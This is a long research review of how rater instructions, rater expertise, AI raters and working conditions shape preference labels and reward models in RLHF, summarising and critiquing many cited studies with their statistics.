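Each group in the training experiments had only ten people. The statistical tests treat each choice as a separate observation, but the 50 choices made by one person are not independent. If choices by the same person had a correlation of just 0.05 (a hypothetical figure), 500 choices from ten people would carry about as much information as 145 independent ones. The large shifts towards partial return would probably remain statistically significant after correcting for this, but the smaller ones might not.

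The researchers also removed people who failed a comprehension test or preferred a path that hit a sheep. In the training experiment on the delivery game, this removed 9 of 19 people from the control group, 9 of 19 from the partial-return group and only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the remaining groups were no longer a purely random split. Because the control group had lost its least careful members, the benefit of regret training probably looked smaller than it was.

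### How much can one question do?

Changing the question raters are asked is much cheaper than training them. Asking about immediate outcomes raised the share of choices that matched partial return from 54.8% to 65.2%, about half the increase from training. Asking about decision-making had no clear effect on choices. Each of these groups had nine people.

The wording can also have unintended effects. In a follow-up, the researchers added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, so a good decision could turn out badly. Regret measures how good the decision to enter a tunnel was, while another rule, change in expected return, measures how it turned out.

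To encourage raters to judge paths by how they turned out, the researchers asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" Choices moved only slightly towards judging by outcome, and a statistical test found a significant shift towards regret instead. The question about decision-making should have favoured regret, but the share of choices matching regret fell from 65.9% to 61.2%, a difference that was not significant.

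The researchers chose the questions for the original rewording experiment by proposing candidates and voting on them. That is probably more care than many instructions get, and one of the two questions still had little effect. A developer who rewords a guideline should test it on raters before assuming they will understand it as intended.

### What raters believe about the model

Instructions can also change choices by changing what raters expect of the system they are training. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but a rater who prefers it may teach a clumsy driver to take it and fall off the cliff.

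Participants were randomly assigned to watch a simulated self-driving car behave well, to watch it drift across lanes and crash, or to watch no video. Everyone then judged 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but in each pair one car drove faster and the other more cautiously.

People who had seen the crashes favoured cautious driving more than those who had seen the good driver (p = 0.015), but the effect was small. If one person is drawn at random from each group, the one who saw the crashes is 31 percentage points more likely than the other to be the more cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video, so the study doesn't show whether the good driving, the crashes or both changed people's judgement.

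Of the 259 people who took part, the analysis used 46 in each group and counted only the answers they gave with extreme confidence. The researchers did this to remove careless responses, but a belief about the car might matter most when people are unsure.

This experiment measured labels. The researchers trained driving policies in a separate grid world, using simulated preferences. When the agent moved without error, policies trained on labels from a simulated rater who assumed perfect control earned an average return of 7.92, compared with 3.47 when the rater assumed heavy random error. When the agent did make that much error, the average return was −7.36 with a rater who assumed it and −8.45 with one who assumed perfect control. But when the agent made a small amount of error, the accurate belief led to a lower return (1.47) than the belief in perfect control (3.11).

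They also prove a bound for a simple setting where choices contain no noise. If a rater misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained agent loses at most δ / (1 − γ) in expected return, where γ is the weight on future rewards. When γ is 0.9, an error of one point can lower expected return by up to ten points.

Nobody has repeated this with chatbot answers. A rater who has just seen a model invent a drug interaction would probably value the caveat in answer A more. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters what the current model does, as long as the examples are representative. Hand-picked examples could steer raters towards the result the developer prefers.

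### Choosing differently because an AI will learn from it

People may also choose differently just because they know they are training an AI. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) tested this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects. If the second player rejects, neither gets anything.

In one experiment, 110 people were told that their decisions would train an AI they would meet in a later session, and 103 others were told nothing about training. Everyone responded to 24 offers of $1 to $6, half from an AI and half from a person. Those who thought they were training an AI rejected more offers of $3 or less, but the two groups treated the fairer offers alike.

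Rejecting an offer cost very little. The researchers picked one round at random and paid 5% of the person's winnings from it, so turning down $3 cost 15 cents if that round was picked, or less than a cent on average. The experiment shows that people change their choices when fairness costs them almost nothing, but it gives little evidence of what they would do if it cost more.

People might also have rejected low offers so that the AI would make them better ones later. But in a second experiment, people behaved the same way when the AI would later make offers to others and not to them. TRIADS, the university institute that funded the research, reports similar results when the AI would not make later offers to anyone in the study.

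People who change their behavior while training an AI can keep the new behavior after the training ends. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), people who had trained an AI came back to play again, and the researchers told them that their choices would no longer be used for training. They still rejected unfair offers more often.

They may not have done this to improve the AI. The researchers did not ask about motives, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a news release from Washington University in St. Louis. In it, Kool suggested that people may just have followed a natural tendency to reject unfair offers. Later experiments in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) support that reading. People could have earned more by deliberately accepting low offers, but they rejected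 them, which suggests they relied more on intuition than calculation.

These experiments measured choices, and none trained a reward model. They still raise a problem for descriptive guidelines, because paid raters generally know that a model will learn from their choices. A rater who prefers the shorter answer about the two medicines might choose the one with the caveat because they think an AI should warn people. That choice reflects a real opinion about how models should behave, but not necessarily what the rater would like to read.

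### Instructions for judging text

The clearest experiment on written guidelines comes from *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021), which proposed the distinction between descriptive and prescriptive labelling. The researchers randomly assigned 60 people to three groups, all of which labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

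| Instructions | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Telling people to apply criteria made a difference only when the criteria were detailed. People given only a short definition also disagreed about much the same posts as people giving their own opinion, so they were probably using personal judgement. This suggests that raters given a brief instruction such as "choose the more helpful answer" will use their own standards, even if the developer means the instruction as a rule.

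The detailed guidelines increased agreement mostly by getting people to apply the rarer label to the same posts, rather than by getting them to give nearly every post the same label. The kappas imply that people used the rarer label for about 17% of judgements with detailed guidelines and about 20% without them, assuming it was the same label throughout.

This is strong evidence that guidelines can change labels. But the study measured agreement and did not train a model. Hate speech may also be easier to define than a better answer, since a company can list protected groups and forbidden acts but can't easily list everything that makes an explanation good.

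Another way to guide raters is to have them judge separate qualities before giving an overall verdict. In *DMoERM*, Quan (2024) randomly divided 200 pairs of creative texts into two sets. Three raters ranked the pairs in one set directly. For the other set, they first scored each text on how well it followed the request, expressiveness, readability, richness of content and logic. They agreed more on the separate qualities than on the direct rankings, and scoring the qualities first also increased their agreement on the overall verdict.

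A result from three raters shows that the method can work, but not how well it would work for a large team. Scoring the qualities first may also have encouraged raters to add up the same five scores instead of using their own weighting. A quality missing from the form, such as humour, could then be left out of the verdict.

Quan then built a reward model from separate qualities. Its accuracy on role-play conversations rose from 56% to 68% during training. But an AI system labeled the qualities, and the reward model's structure also changed, so the gain doesn't show what happens when people judge the qualities separately. Quan measured only agreement for the human raters.

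### More detailed guidelines for AI raters

*AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) followed the effect of different rater instructions through to a trained language model, but its rater was an AI. It had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct score answers from 0 to 9 under six sets of instructions, then turned the scores into preference pairs. It trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on each set of pairs with direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. The prompts and the number of pairs stayed the same.

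| What the AI rater did | Guidelines | Trained model's average benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Scored one answer at a time | None | 43.45 |
| Scored two answers together | None | 41.47 |
| Scored two answers together | General | 41.30 |
| Scored two together, with an explanation | None | 41.75 |
| Scored two together, with an explanation | General | 41.23 |
| Scored two together, with an explanation | Detailed, for each task | 40.33 |

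The model averaged 34.03 before preference training. Every version of the training raised that score, and the choice of instructions mattered less than whether the model was trained on preferences at all. General guidelines made little difference. Detailed ones lowered the score by 0.9 points compared with general ones, and He and colleagues think the checklists kept the AI rater from using its wider judgement.

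Human raters may still need guidelines. A language model wrote the detailed guidelines, so they may have been poor. An AI rater has also already learned a lot about what people like, including from other people's preference data, while a new human rater has not learned what a particular developer wants.

The result is also consistent with the experiment on hate speech, because the two studies measured different things. Detailed guidelines can make raters far more consistent and still lead them to judge the wrong features. An average over benchmarks for chat, coding and reasoning is also a poor measure of a model's priorities, because two models could score the same while one adds caveats to medical answers and the other leaves them out.

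### The missing experiment

The most direct test would be to have human raters compare the same language-model answers under different guidelines, then train a reward model on each set of choices. No published study seems to have done this, though laboratories may have done it privately.

Comparing existing public datasets is a poor way to isolate the effect of rater guidelines. Nvidia's and Anthropic's datasets differ in their guidelines, but also in their prompts, answers, raters and when the raters worked. Any of these could explain a difference between reward models trained on the two datasets.

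A simple experiment could test this. A developer would randomly split one pool of raters into three groups. One group would get a guideline that rewards honest uncertainty, another would get one that rewards brevity, and the third would get the same guideline as one of the first two. All three groups would judge identical pairs of answers. The developer would then train several reward models on each group's choices and compare their scores on new answers. Comparing the two groups that share a guideline would show how much reward models differ by chance.

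A study would need relatively few people to detect a change in the labels. Suppose a guideline raises the share of raters choosing answers like A from 45% to 55%. The study would need about 390 independent choices per group to have an 80% chance of detecting this. If each rater judges 50 pairs, and the correlation between choices by the same rater is again 0.05, that means about 27 raters per group.

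Training the reward models would take far more data. For each guideline, a study might need tens of thousands of comparisons, as OpenAI's 2020 summarisation project did. A laboratory that already collects that much data could reduce the extra cost by running the test when it revises its guidelines. Half its raters would keep using the old version for a few weeks, and both halves would judge the same pairs.

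## Do experts, crowd workers and AI raters teach different things?

A developer can also keep the guidelines fixed and change who does the rating. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares crowd workers' and experts' judgements of the same answers, using MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. Two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each pair on a five-point scale.

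People within a group often disagreed, so Jha's main analysis used only the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowd workers gave the same verdict as each other and the two experts did too. The experts' verdict differed from the crowd workers' on 23.6% of these pairs, counting a tie as a verdict. The groups chose opposite winners on 9.2%, or about 265 pairs. But when Jha ranked the six models by how often their answers won, the order was the same with either group's labels.

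### Why the ranking did not change

A ranking of models averages over many pairs, so disagreements between experts and crowd workers can cancel out. Suppose a model appears in 1,000 pairs and the experts reverse the crowd workers' verdict on 92 of them, 50 in the model's favour and 42 against. The model's win rate is then only 0.8 percentage points higher with the experts' verdicts. In MultiPref, switching from experts to crowd workers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points.

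Such small shifts reorder two models only when their scores are close. The gaps between neighbouring models were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. Jha estimates that the closest two had a 38% chance of swapping places, and that changing the raters would alter the rank of at least one of the six models 28% of the time. With ten models spread evenly over the same range, the estimate rises to 86%, and with 20 a change in the ranking is almost certain. The unchanged ranking is therefore weak evidence that the choice of raters doesn't matter.

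### Would a reward model be affected?

A reward model is trained on the label for each pair, not on the models' average win rates. Jha therefore expects the 9.2% to affect reward models, but calls this a conjecture because the study didn't train any.

The caution is justified because a reward model also averages across similar pairs. Reversals scattered at random mostly weaken the preference it learns. If 75% of labels favour one kind of answer, reversing a random 9.2% of all labels lowers that share to 70% and the fitted reward gap from 1.10 to 0.87, but the gap still favours the same kind of answer. If all the reversals instead fall on one kind of pair that makes up a tenth of the data, such as answers that differ mainly in a caveat, then 92% of those pairs have the opposite winner, and the reward model learns the opposite preference for those pairs.

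Jha found that the groups differed about as often when the two models were far apart in quality as when they were closely matched. A breakdown by subject or answer length would be a better guide to what a reward model would learn.

The reversals also don't prove that experts apply a different standard. Suppose that every rater, expert or not, has the same 80% chance of preferring A on every pair. Among the pairs where both groups are unanimous, they would still choose opposite winners 11% of the time, purely by chance:

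2 × 0.8² × 0.2² / (0.8² + 0.2²)² = 0.11

Real response pairs vary in difficulty, which would change the figure. Measuring the chance level directly would require two pairs of experts for each item, and MultiPref has only one.

### Is there an expert standard?

The two experts who compared each pair of answers disagreed 50.1% of the time. They could favour either answer or call a tie, so they agreed more often than they would have by guessing, but not by much. If the three outcomes were equally common, kappa would be about 0.25.

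For many pairs, then, the "expert label" depends on which expert the developer hired. Averaging several experts' labels would make the result more stable, but it would not show that the experts were applying the same standard. MultiPref assumed that raters within a group do not vary, which made the comparison between groups look simpler than it is.

Jha worked alone, with two datasets of six models each. The second has no crowd workers and instead compares the researchers who built MT-Bench, a benchmark for chatbots, with experts they recruited. On the 246 items where each group was unanimous, the two groups chose opposite winners 8.5% of the time, and the ranking of models again stayed the same.

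### Facts, tone and values

Expertise should matter most when one answer is wrong in a way a layperson would miss. A pharmacist can tell whether an answer describes a drug interaction correctly, and a programmer can spot code that looks fine but fails on an empty file. If both answers are accurate, the pharmacist has no special authority over how warm the tone should be. Professional experience can help in choosing between a caveat and a shorter answer, but the choice also depends on what the reader wants.

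If this is right, professionals should agree more about facts than about overall quality, and on the whole they do. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians judged whether answers were correct with an average kappa of 0.61, but they agreed much less about how difficult the questions were. In *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, experts had a kappa of 0.59 when checking whether answers met specific criteria. In *MedKIT* (2026), two clinicians' scores correlated at 0.76 on structured questions but 0.62 on open-ended recommendations.

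Agreement was lower when physicians compared whole answers. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) matched 149 practising US physicians to questions in their own specialties. The physicians compared answers from four AI systems on accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, completeness and ease of checking. Kappa was between 0.23 and 0.38 on the first four criteria and only 0.09 on ease of checking. The study also reports agreement rates of 74% to 77%, but it counts two verdicts as agreeing if they are within one step on a five-point scale. Two people choosing at random would agree by this standard 52% of the time.

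Accuracy is where specialists should have the clearest advantage, so a kappa of at most 0.38 is surprisingly low. Perhaps current systems make so few plain errors that physicians have little basis for choosing between answers. Length also seems to have affected the accuracy ratings, since each of the four systems won more of these comparisons than it lost when its answer was the longer one. A longer answer may contain more correct information, but the physicians rated completeness separately. OpenEvidence ran the survey, and its own system came first. Only 1.2% of the physicians it contacted completed the survey.

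Mental health gives the clearest case of experts disagreeing about values. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists received a detailed rubric and a 90-minute calibration session with practice ratings and discussion, then scored 360 answers on eight qualities. Their reliability, measured by the intraclass correlation (roughly the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers), was between 0.09 and 0.30. They disagreed more about answers on suicide and psychosis than about answers on attention deficit disorder.

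Interviews helped to explain why. Reliability was lowest for ratings of how clearly an answer set out the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the answers a 2 out of 5 on this quality because they did not explicitly remind the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. Another thought it was enough for an answer to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. Neither had made a factual mistake, and another hour of calibration would probably have resolved the disagreement only if one of them had given way.

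| What professionals judged | Study | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a clinical answer is correct | *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* | Kappa | 0.61 |
| Whether an answer meets a stated criterion | *PRBench* | Kappa | 0.59 |
| Which answer is more accurate, useful, complete or better sourced | Feng and colleagues | Weighted kappa | 0.23 to 0.38 |
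| How difficult a question is | *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.21 |
| How good or harmful a mental-health answer is | Jafari and colleagues | Intraclass correlation | 0.09 to 0.30 |
| Which answer is easier to check | Feng and colleagues | Weighted kappa | 0.09 |

The measures in the table differ, so only the large gaps are meaningful. Scores also make raters seem to disagree more than preferences do. If one psychiatrist is always one point stricter than another, the intraclass correlation falls, but the two could still choose the same answer from every pair.

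### What reward models learn from specialists

Wang and colleagues used Nvidia's HelpSteer3-Preference dataset to train separate reward models on the choices of general raters, raters with science degrees, programmers, and fluent speakers of languages other than English. They then tested how often each model picked the better answer on two public benchmarks, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. In one part of RM-Bench, the correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the wrong one, and in another part the reverse is true.

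| Whose choices the reward model learned from | Code, RM-Bench | Code, JudgeBench | Knowledge, JudgeBench | RM-Bench, correct answer longer or more formatted | RM-Bench, wrong answer longer or more formatted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General raters | 63.1% | 59.5% | 63.6% | 90.4% | 67.5% |
| Raters with science degrees | 68.5% | 66.7% | 63.0% | 90.6% | 70.1% |
| Programmers | 65.5% | 54.8% | 74.0% | 94.0% | 52.2% |
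| Speakers of other languages | 66.8% | 59.5% | 66.2% | 86.5% | 80.0% |

The reward models' strengths did not simply match their raters' expertise. The science graduates' model judged code better than the programmers' model on both benchmarks, though the 12-point gap on JudgeBench amounts to only five of its 42 coding pairs. The science graduates' model also did no better than the general raters' model on questions of knowledge.

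Wang and colleagues suspect their guidelines, which told the programmers to consider whether code had enough comments and followed an established style, as well as whether it was correct. Both benchmarks count only correctness. Appearance also affected the programmers' model most. It did best of the four when the correct answer was longer or more formatted, but little better than chance when the wrong answer was.

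This fits the idea that a guideline can influence a reward model more than the raters' expertise does. Programmers who look for comments will tend to choose longer code, and a reward model could learn from their choices to prefer length. But the researchers had no comparison group of programmers who weren't given the instruction, and the four datasets also differ in size and prompts.

Length also affected results outside code. A reward model trained on all the English-language data picked the correct answer 84.6% of the time when both answers were concise, but only 59.8% when the wrong one was longer. The multilingual model's accuracy fell less, from 84.7% to 78.3%. Its raters' fluency in another language may explain the smaller drop, but they also worked for a different vendor and judged different prompts.

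### AI raters and their prompts

An AI rater's guidelines are a prompt, and developers usually calibrate the rater by comparing its judgments with human labels, so the result depends on which humans they choose. Jha had three openly available models, two from Qwen and one from Google, judge samples of 2,500 MultiPref pairs. All three agreed with the crowd workers more often than with the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. The model with the largest gap agreed with crowd workers 54% of the time and with experts 47% of the time, and a developer could accurately report either figure as its agreement with humans.

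If experts and crowd workers were interchangeable, an AI rater should agree with both about equally, so the gap is stronger evidence of a difference in judgment than the reversals are. But it is still fairly weak evidence. These figures cover only pairs on which the AI rater gave the same verdict when the order of the answers was swapped. Jha's planned main analysis, which covers all the pairs, gave gaps of 2.2 to 4.3 points, and for two of the models the range of error around the gap included zero.

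The cause is unknown. Jha suggests that these models may have learned crowd workers' tastes from the preference data they were trained on, but could not test this without knowing where that data came from.

Seemingly minor details of the set-up had larger effects. Swapping the order of the two answers reversed between 24% and 45% of the verdicts, depending on the model. In a test on 500 pairs, Jha kept the wording of the prompt and changed only the output format, from a short structured record to a single digit. The AI rater gave the same verdict on 47.2% of the pairs. Of the reversals, 146 went from A to B and three from B to A. A developer who calibrated the rater in one format could not rely on that calibration when using the other.

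More detailed prompts are not a reliable cure, since detailed guidelines lowered the trained model's benchmark score in the AIR experiment.

### As good as an expert?

AI raters often agree with experts about as well as experts agree with one another. *PRBench* tested three AI raters, and two of them had a kappa of 0.60 with the experts, compared with 0.59 between experts. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared ten pairs of research reports. An AI rater agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 58% of the time.

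Like OpenAI's summarisation raters, the AI rater could match individual experts more often than they match one another just by staying close to their common view, so its higher agreement does not mean that it had better judgement.

An AI rater can also agree with experts fairly often and still fail to flag the most harmful responses. In *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), 15 clinicians rated simulated conversations between chatbots and users who might be at risk of suicide. The AI rater matched clinicians on 41% to 60% of ratings, depending on the quality being judged, while clinicians matched each other on only 36% to 48%. But the clinicians used the rating "Actively Damaging" 7% of the time, and the AI rater never used it. A reward model trained on the AI rater's ratings would have had no examples labelled as the worst behaviour.

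Feng and colleagues gave three AI raters the same comparisons they gave their physicians. The AI raters generally agreed with the physicians about which of the four systems was best, but not about the order of the rest. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking as the physicians' and −1 means the reverse, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.47, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.27 and GPT-5.5 averaged −0.20. GPT-5.5 strongly preferred its own answers, especially on accuracy. Pooling the three raters' verdicts did not help, and the combined verdicts averaged −0.07.

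### Calibrating an AI rater

In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of calibrating an AI rater to score answers as physicians do, using a published rubric. Physicians agreed with each other on 67% to 95% of scores, depending on the type of case. No AI rater given only the rubric matched that level of agreement on all five types. On one set of diagnostic cases with a 19-point rubric, Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with physicians 68% of the time, GPT-5 30% and Claude Opus 4.6 28%.

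On average, Claude scored one set of cases lower than physicians did (71% versus 88%) and another set higher (82% versus 78%), so a developer could not fix the disagreement by adjusting for a consistently harsh or lenient rater.

The researchers then further trained a smaller open model, Qwen3-32B, on physicians' scores. For the diagnostic cases, training on 93 scored answers from just two cases raised its agreement with physicians from 46% to 61%. Across the five types of case, agreement rose by 4 to 15 points. Putting five scored examples in the prompt worked less reliably, and lowered agreement on one type from 76% to 67%. An automatically optimised prompt lowered agreement on another type from 72% to 63%.

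OpenAI's summarisation raters also learned part of their standard from practice and feedback. This model learned more from correctly scored examples than from a description of the standard, provided that it was trained on the examples. A stronger model might make better use of a prompt.

Training of this kind copies the reference group's habits along with its knowledge. Buckley and colleagues' AI rater gave full marks to a borderline diagnosis, and they suggest it may have learned leniency from the physicians it was trained on. They propose using this effect deliberately, by training one version on generalists and another on specialists to see whether a study's conclusions change.

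### What people add to AI labels

The studies above compare verdicts, but Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, measured how the way training pairs are checked affects reward models. They started from an existing reward model and added pairs from public datasets. Pairs that only AI raters had checked raised the average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Pairs that people had checked raised it by 2.3 points. When the AI raters' prompt included similar pairs with human labels, the score was 0.9 points higher than without them.

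In a separate experiment the same people labelled three sets of pairs, with more help each time. The starting model scored 71.0.

| What the raters had | Reward model's average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also AI-written notes, including a guideline for that pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 | 3.2 |

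This is close to the missing experiment on guidelines, but each set contained different pairs. Reward models trained on the three sets beforehand already differed by up to 0.6 points, nearly as much as the gain from the notes. Moving to the full protocol made a much larger difference, but it combined stricter instructions with better tools, so we can't separate their effects.

The small gain from unaided people fits the argument in *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) that existing reward models often outperform non-expert raters, so only the best human labels can still improve them. In the Skywork experiment, the same raters produced much better labels when they had to look up facts and have an AI system run the code, so their qualifications cannot explain the gain. When answers can be checked, a careful person with a search engine may provide much of what a developer hopes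 to get from an expert.

Several of the benchmarks test whether an answer is correct, so the gains are weaker evidence about tone or values. The full protocol also doesn't fully separate human raters from AI raters. The researchers call the labels human because a person made the final decision, but that person could consult a leading AI model first.

### Matching the spread of opinion

When experts disagree over values, a single verdict from an AI rater misrepresents them even if it matches the majority. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) compared physicians with language models on clinical decisions that involve values. On a typical case, the physicians were about as divided as a group split 72 to 28 between two options. When asked about each case ten times, the models typically gave the same answer at least nine times on 82% of cases. They were no less consistent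 on the cases that divided the physicians most.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Judging with Confidence*, trained AI raters to predict what share of people would prefer each answer. Their best method needs only one vote per pair. The AI rater states a probability p that a rater will prefer answer B, and then receives

reward = 1 − (p − y)²

where y is 1 if the rater did prefer B and 0 if not. Suppose 70% of people prefer B. An AI rater that always says 100% earns 0.70 on average, and one that says 70% earns 0.79, which is the highest possible. Over many pairs, the reward therefore favours honest estimates of how opinion divides, although no single vote contains that information.

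The method reduced the typical error in the predicted share from about 33 percentage points to 28 for one small model, Gemma-2-9B. A much simpler correction, which only rescales the model's confidence, reduced it to 29. The benefits were larger for another small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, which after training gave consistent verdicts on 90% of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped, compared with 50% to 74% under the other methods.

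Li and colleagues also found that models learned more from 50,000 pairs with one vote each than from 5,000 pairs with ten votes each. That would support paying for only one rater per pair, as some developers do, but the training method also differed between the two, which may explain some of the result.

The training votes came from another language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, which answered as a series of invented personas because few datasets have enough human votes on each pair. The researchers then tested the finished AI raters on 1,000 comparisons that three people had each judged. The trained Gemma model agreed with the majority 73% of the time, compared with 66% for GPT-4. But the test used only the majority verdict, so it does not show whether the predicted vote shares match how real people split.

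## Do raters keep to their training once the work begins?

During calibration, a rater who makes a mistake is usually told. In ordinary work, the rater judges a pair, often alone, and moves on to the next. The rater may be tired, rushed or copying a chatbot's verdict, and the recorded choice would not show it.

### The same pair, three days later

Showing raters the same pair twice can show how consistent they are. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports such a test with ten of its 87 participants. Participants compared answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. In each pair, only one answer drew on notes about the participant's life and tastes. Three days later, the ten repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices.

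| First verdict | Comparisons | Preferred the same answer again |
|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 46 | 73.9% |
| "Slightly better" | 29 | 58.6% |
| Either | 75 | 68.0% |

The scale also included "about the same", so some of the changed verdicts may have been ties rather than reversals.

If raters had a settled preference on every pair but recorded the opposite one time in five, two verdicts on the same pair would match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, whether they came from one rater or from two with identical preferences. Raters can therefore disagree even when they want the same thing. Even a perfect reward model would predict only 80% of the recorded choices. For strong preferences, the same reasoning gives a limit of about 85%. The researchers trained and tested their reward model only on strong preferences, and it reached 72.8%.

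These figures are rough, and with so few comparisons, the 15-point gap between strong and slight preferences could easily be chance. The participants were also untrained people recruited through the website Prolific to give their own views. Trained raters with detailed guidelines might be more consistent. But the researchers had chosen pairs with substantial differences, which should have made the choices easier to repeat.

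Lapses like these may be random, but if tired or distressed raters tend to favour a particular kind of answer, the errors will not average out.

### Strain, mood and attention

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call a lasting change of this kind a "rater state shift", where "state" means a rater's mood, attention and self-regulation during the work. They describe two ways that strain could enter preference data. People who label violent or abusive material may still be affected by it when they move on to comparing answers. The comparisons can also be distressing, for example when a user writes about self-harm.

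One prediction is that raters under strain will favour answers that acknowledge feelings at once, validate them unconditionally and delay practical advice. A reward model could learn to reward that style, and the language model trained with it would then use the style mostly with distressed users.

Raters who share a vendor, schedule and material might also shift together. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give an example in which 1,000 raters, in groups of 200, each judge one pair. If judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 labels carry about as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation makes the average shift harder to measure but does not make it larger.

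Most of the argument is still a hypothesis:

| Claim | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Content moderation and safety labelling can put workers under sustained strain | Documented by researchers and journalists |
| Raters who compare answers work under similar strain | Little direct evidence |
| Strain changes which answers those raters prefer | Untested |
| Raters under the same conditions shift together | Not measured for preference data |
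| A shift in labels can change the reward model and then the language model | Follows from the formulas, but the size in real systems is unknown |
| Models trained on such labels respond differently to distressed users | Pilot study planned |

A developer with timestamps and rater identifiers could check whether raters' choices drift during a session or change after a run of distressing prompts. The developer would have to adjust for changes in topic, model version and guidelines. If the drift disappeared after those adjustments, the hypothesis would be weaker.

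For outsiders, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit of finished models with 200 prompts. Half come from people dealing with trauma or loneliness, a quarter are neutral, and a quarter are borderline cases in which a model might either refuse or offer support. The auditor collects at least five answers to each prompt and measures their style. One measure compares sentences that validate the user's feelings with sentences that suggest help or a solution:

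(validating sentences + 1) / (redirecting sentences + 1)

An answer with five validating sentences and one redirecting sentence scores 3. The hypothesis predicts high scores on prompts about distress and scores closer to 1 on neutral ones.

The planned pilot would apply these measures to three training stages of Tulu 3, an openly released model. But GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for Tulu 3, so the pilot cannot show how strain affects human raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present it only as a test of the measures.

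All five of their predictions also concern emotional support, though their definition of a rater's state is broader. A tired rater might instead choose the longer answer or skip checking a fact. To test for fatigue, a developer could show raters the same pairs at the start and end of a shift, randomly varying which came first. OpenAI's 2020 check for drift compared whole batches, so it could have missed a lapse that recurred every afternoon.

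### Pay, time limits and training

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 people in the United States who produce or check data for AI systems. Between April and July 2025, they answered questions about their work, and 15 of them also gave interviews. The union, which is part of the Communications Workers of America, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, both campaign for better treatment of these workers.

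They tested the survey on union members, then shared it on social media and through worker networks. People with complaints had more reason to respond, so the percentages may not represent the whole workforce. The respondents also included search raters, content writers and other workers, and the main figures do not separate out people who compare AI answers.

Eighty-seven percent of respondents said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. If workers with this complaint were three times as likely to respond as other workers, the share among all workers would still be about 69%. More than half of those given an estimated time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately.

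Respondents earned a median of $15 an hour. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available. AWU-CWA and TechEquity also cite unpaid training time and unclear evaluation metrics as problems.

These conditions could affect raters' labels, though the survey did not examine any. A rater with a few minutes for the question about the two medicines may have time to read both answers but not to check whether the drugs interact. Raters who are not paid for the time they spend studying guidelines lose money by being thorough, whereas OpenAI paid its summarisation raters to practise. Raters who do not know how the company scores them have to guess what it wants.

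The press release for the survey, Alphabet Workers Union's *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (2025), quotes leaders of both groups but no company. In a separate dispute, the vendor Handshake AI suspended contractors and withheld payments, according to a summary of Business Insider's *Some contractors who worked on OpenAI projects say Handshake AI is withholding thousands of dollars in pay*. The company's stated reasons included tasks that took longer than its benchmarks, discrepancies in credentials, and work done outside the United States.

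### Do gold questions reward careful work?

In 2019, Scale AI removed freelancers who did badly on gold questions. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) analysed how a company could also use these questions to encourage careful work, by paying a bonus to raters who pass.

In one version of their model, a rater judges a share e of the pairs carefully and tosses a coin on the rest. If a careful person would give the expected answer to a gold question with probability q, then

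P(expected answer) = e × q + (1 − e) × 1/2

If a fully careful rater gives the expected answer to a gold question 95% of the time, a rater who is careful on half the pairs and guesses on the rest gives it about 73% of the time. If the fully careful rater gives it only 50% of the time, so does the other rater, and the question can't be used to measure care. Gold questions therefore need clear answers. They also have to look like ordinary questions, or raters can be careful only on the gold ones.

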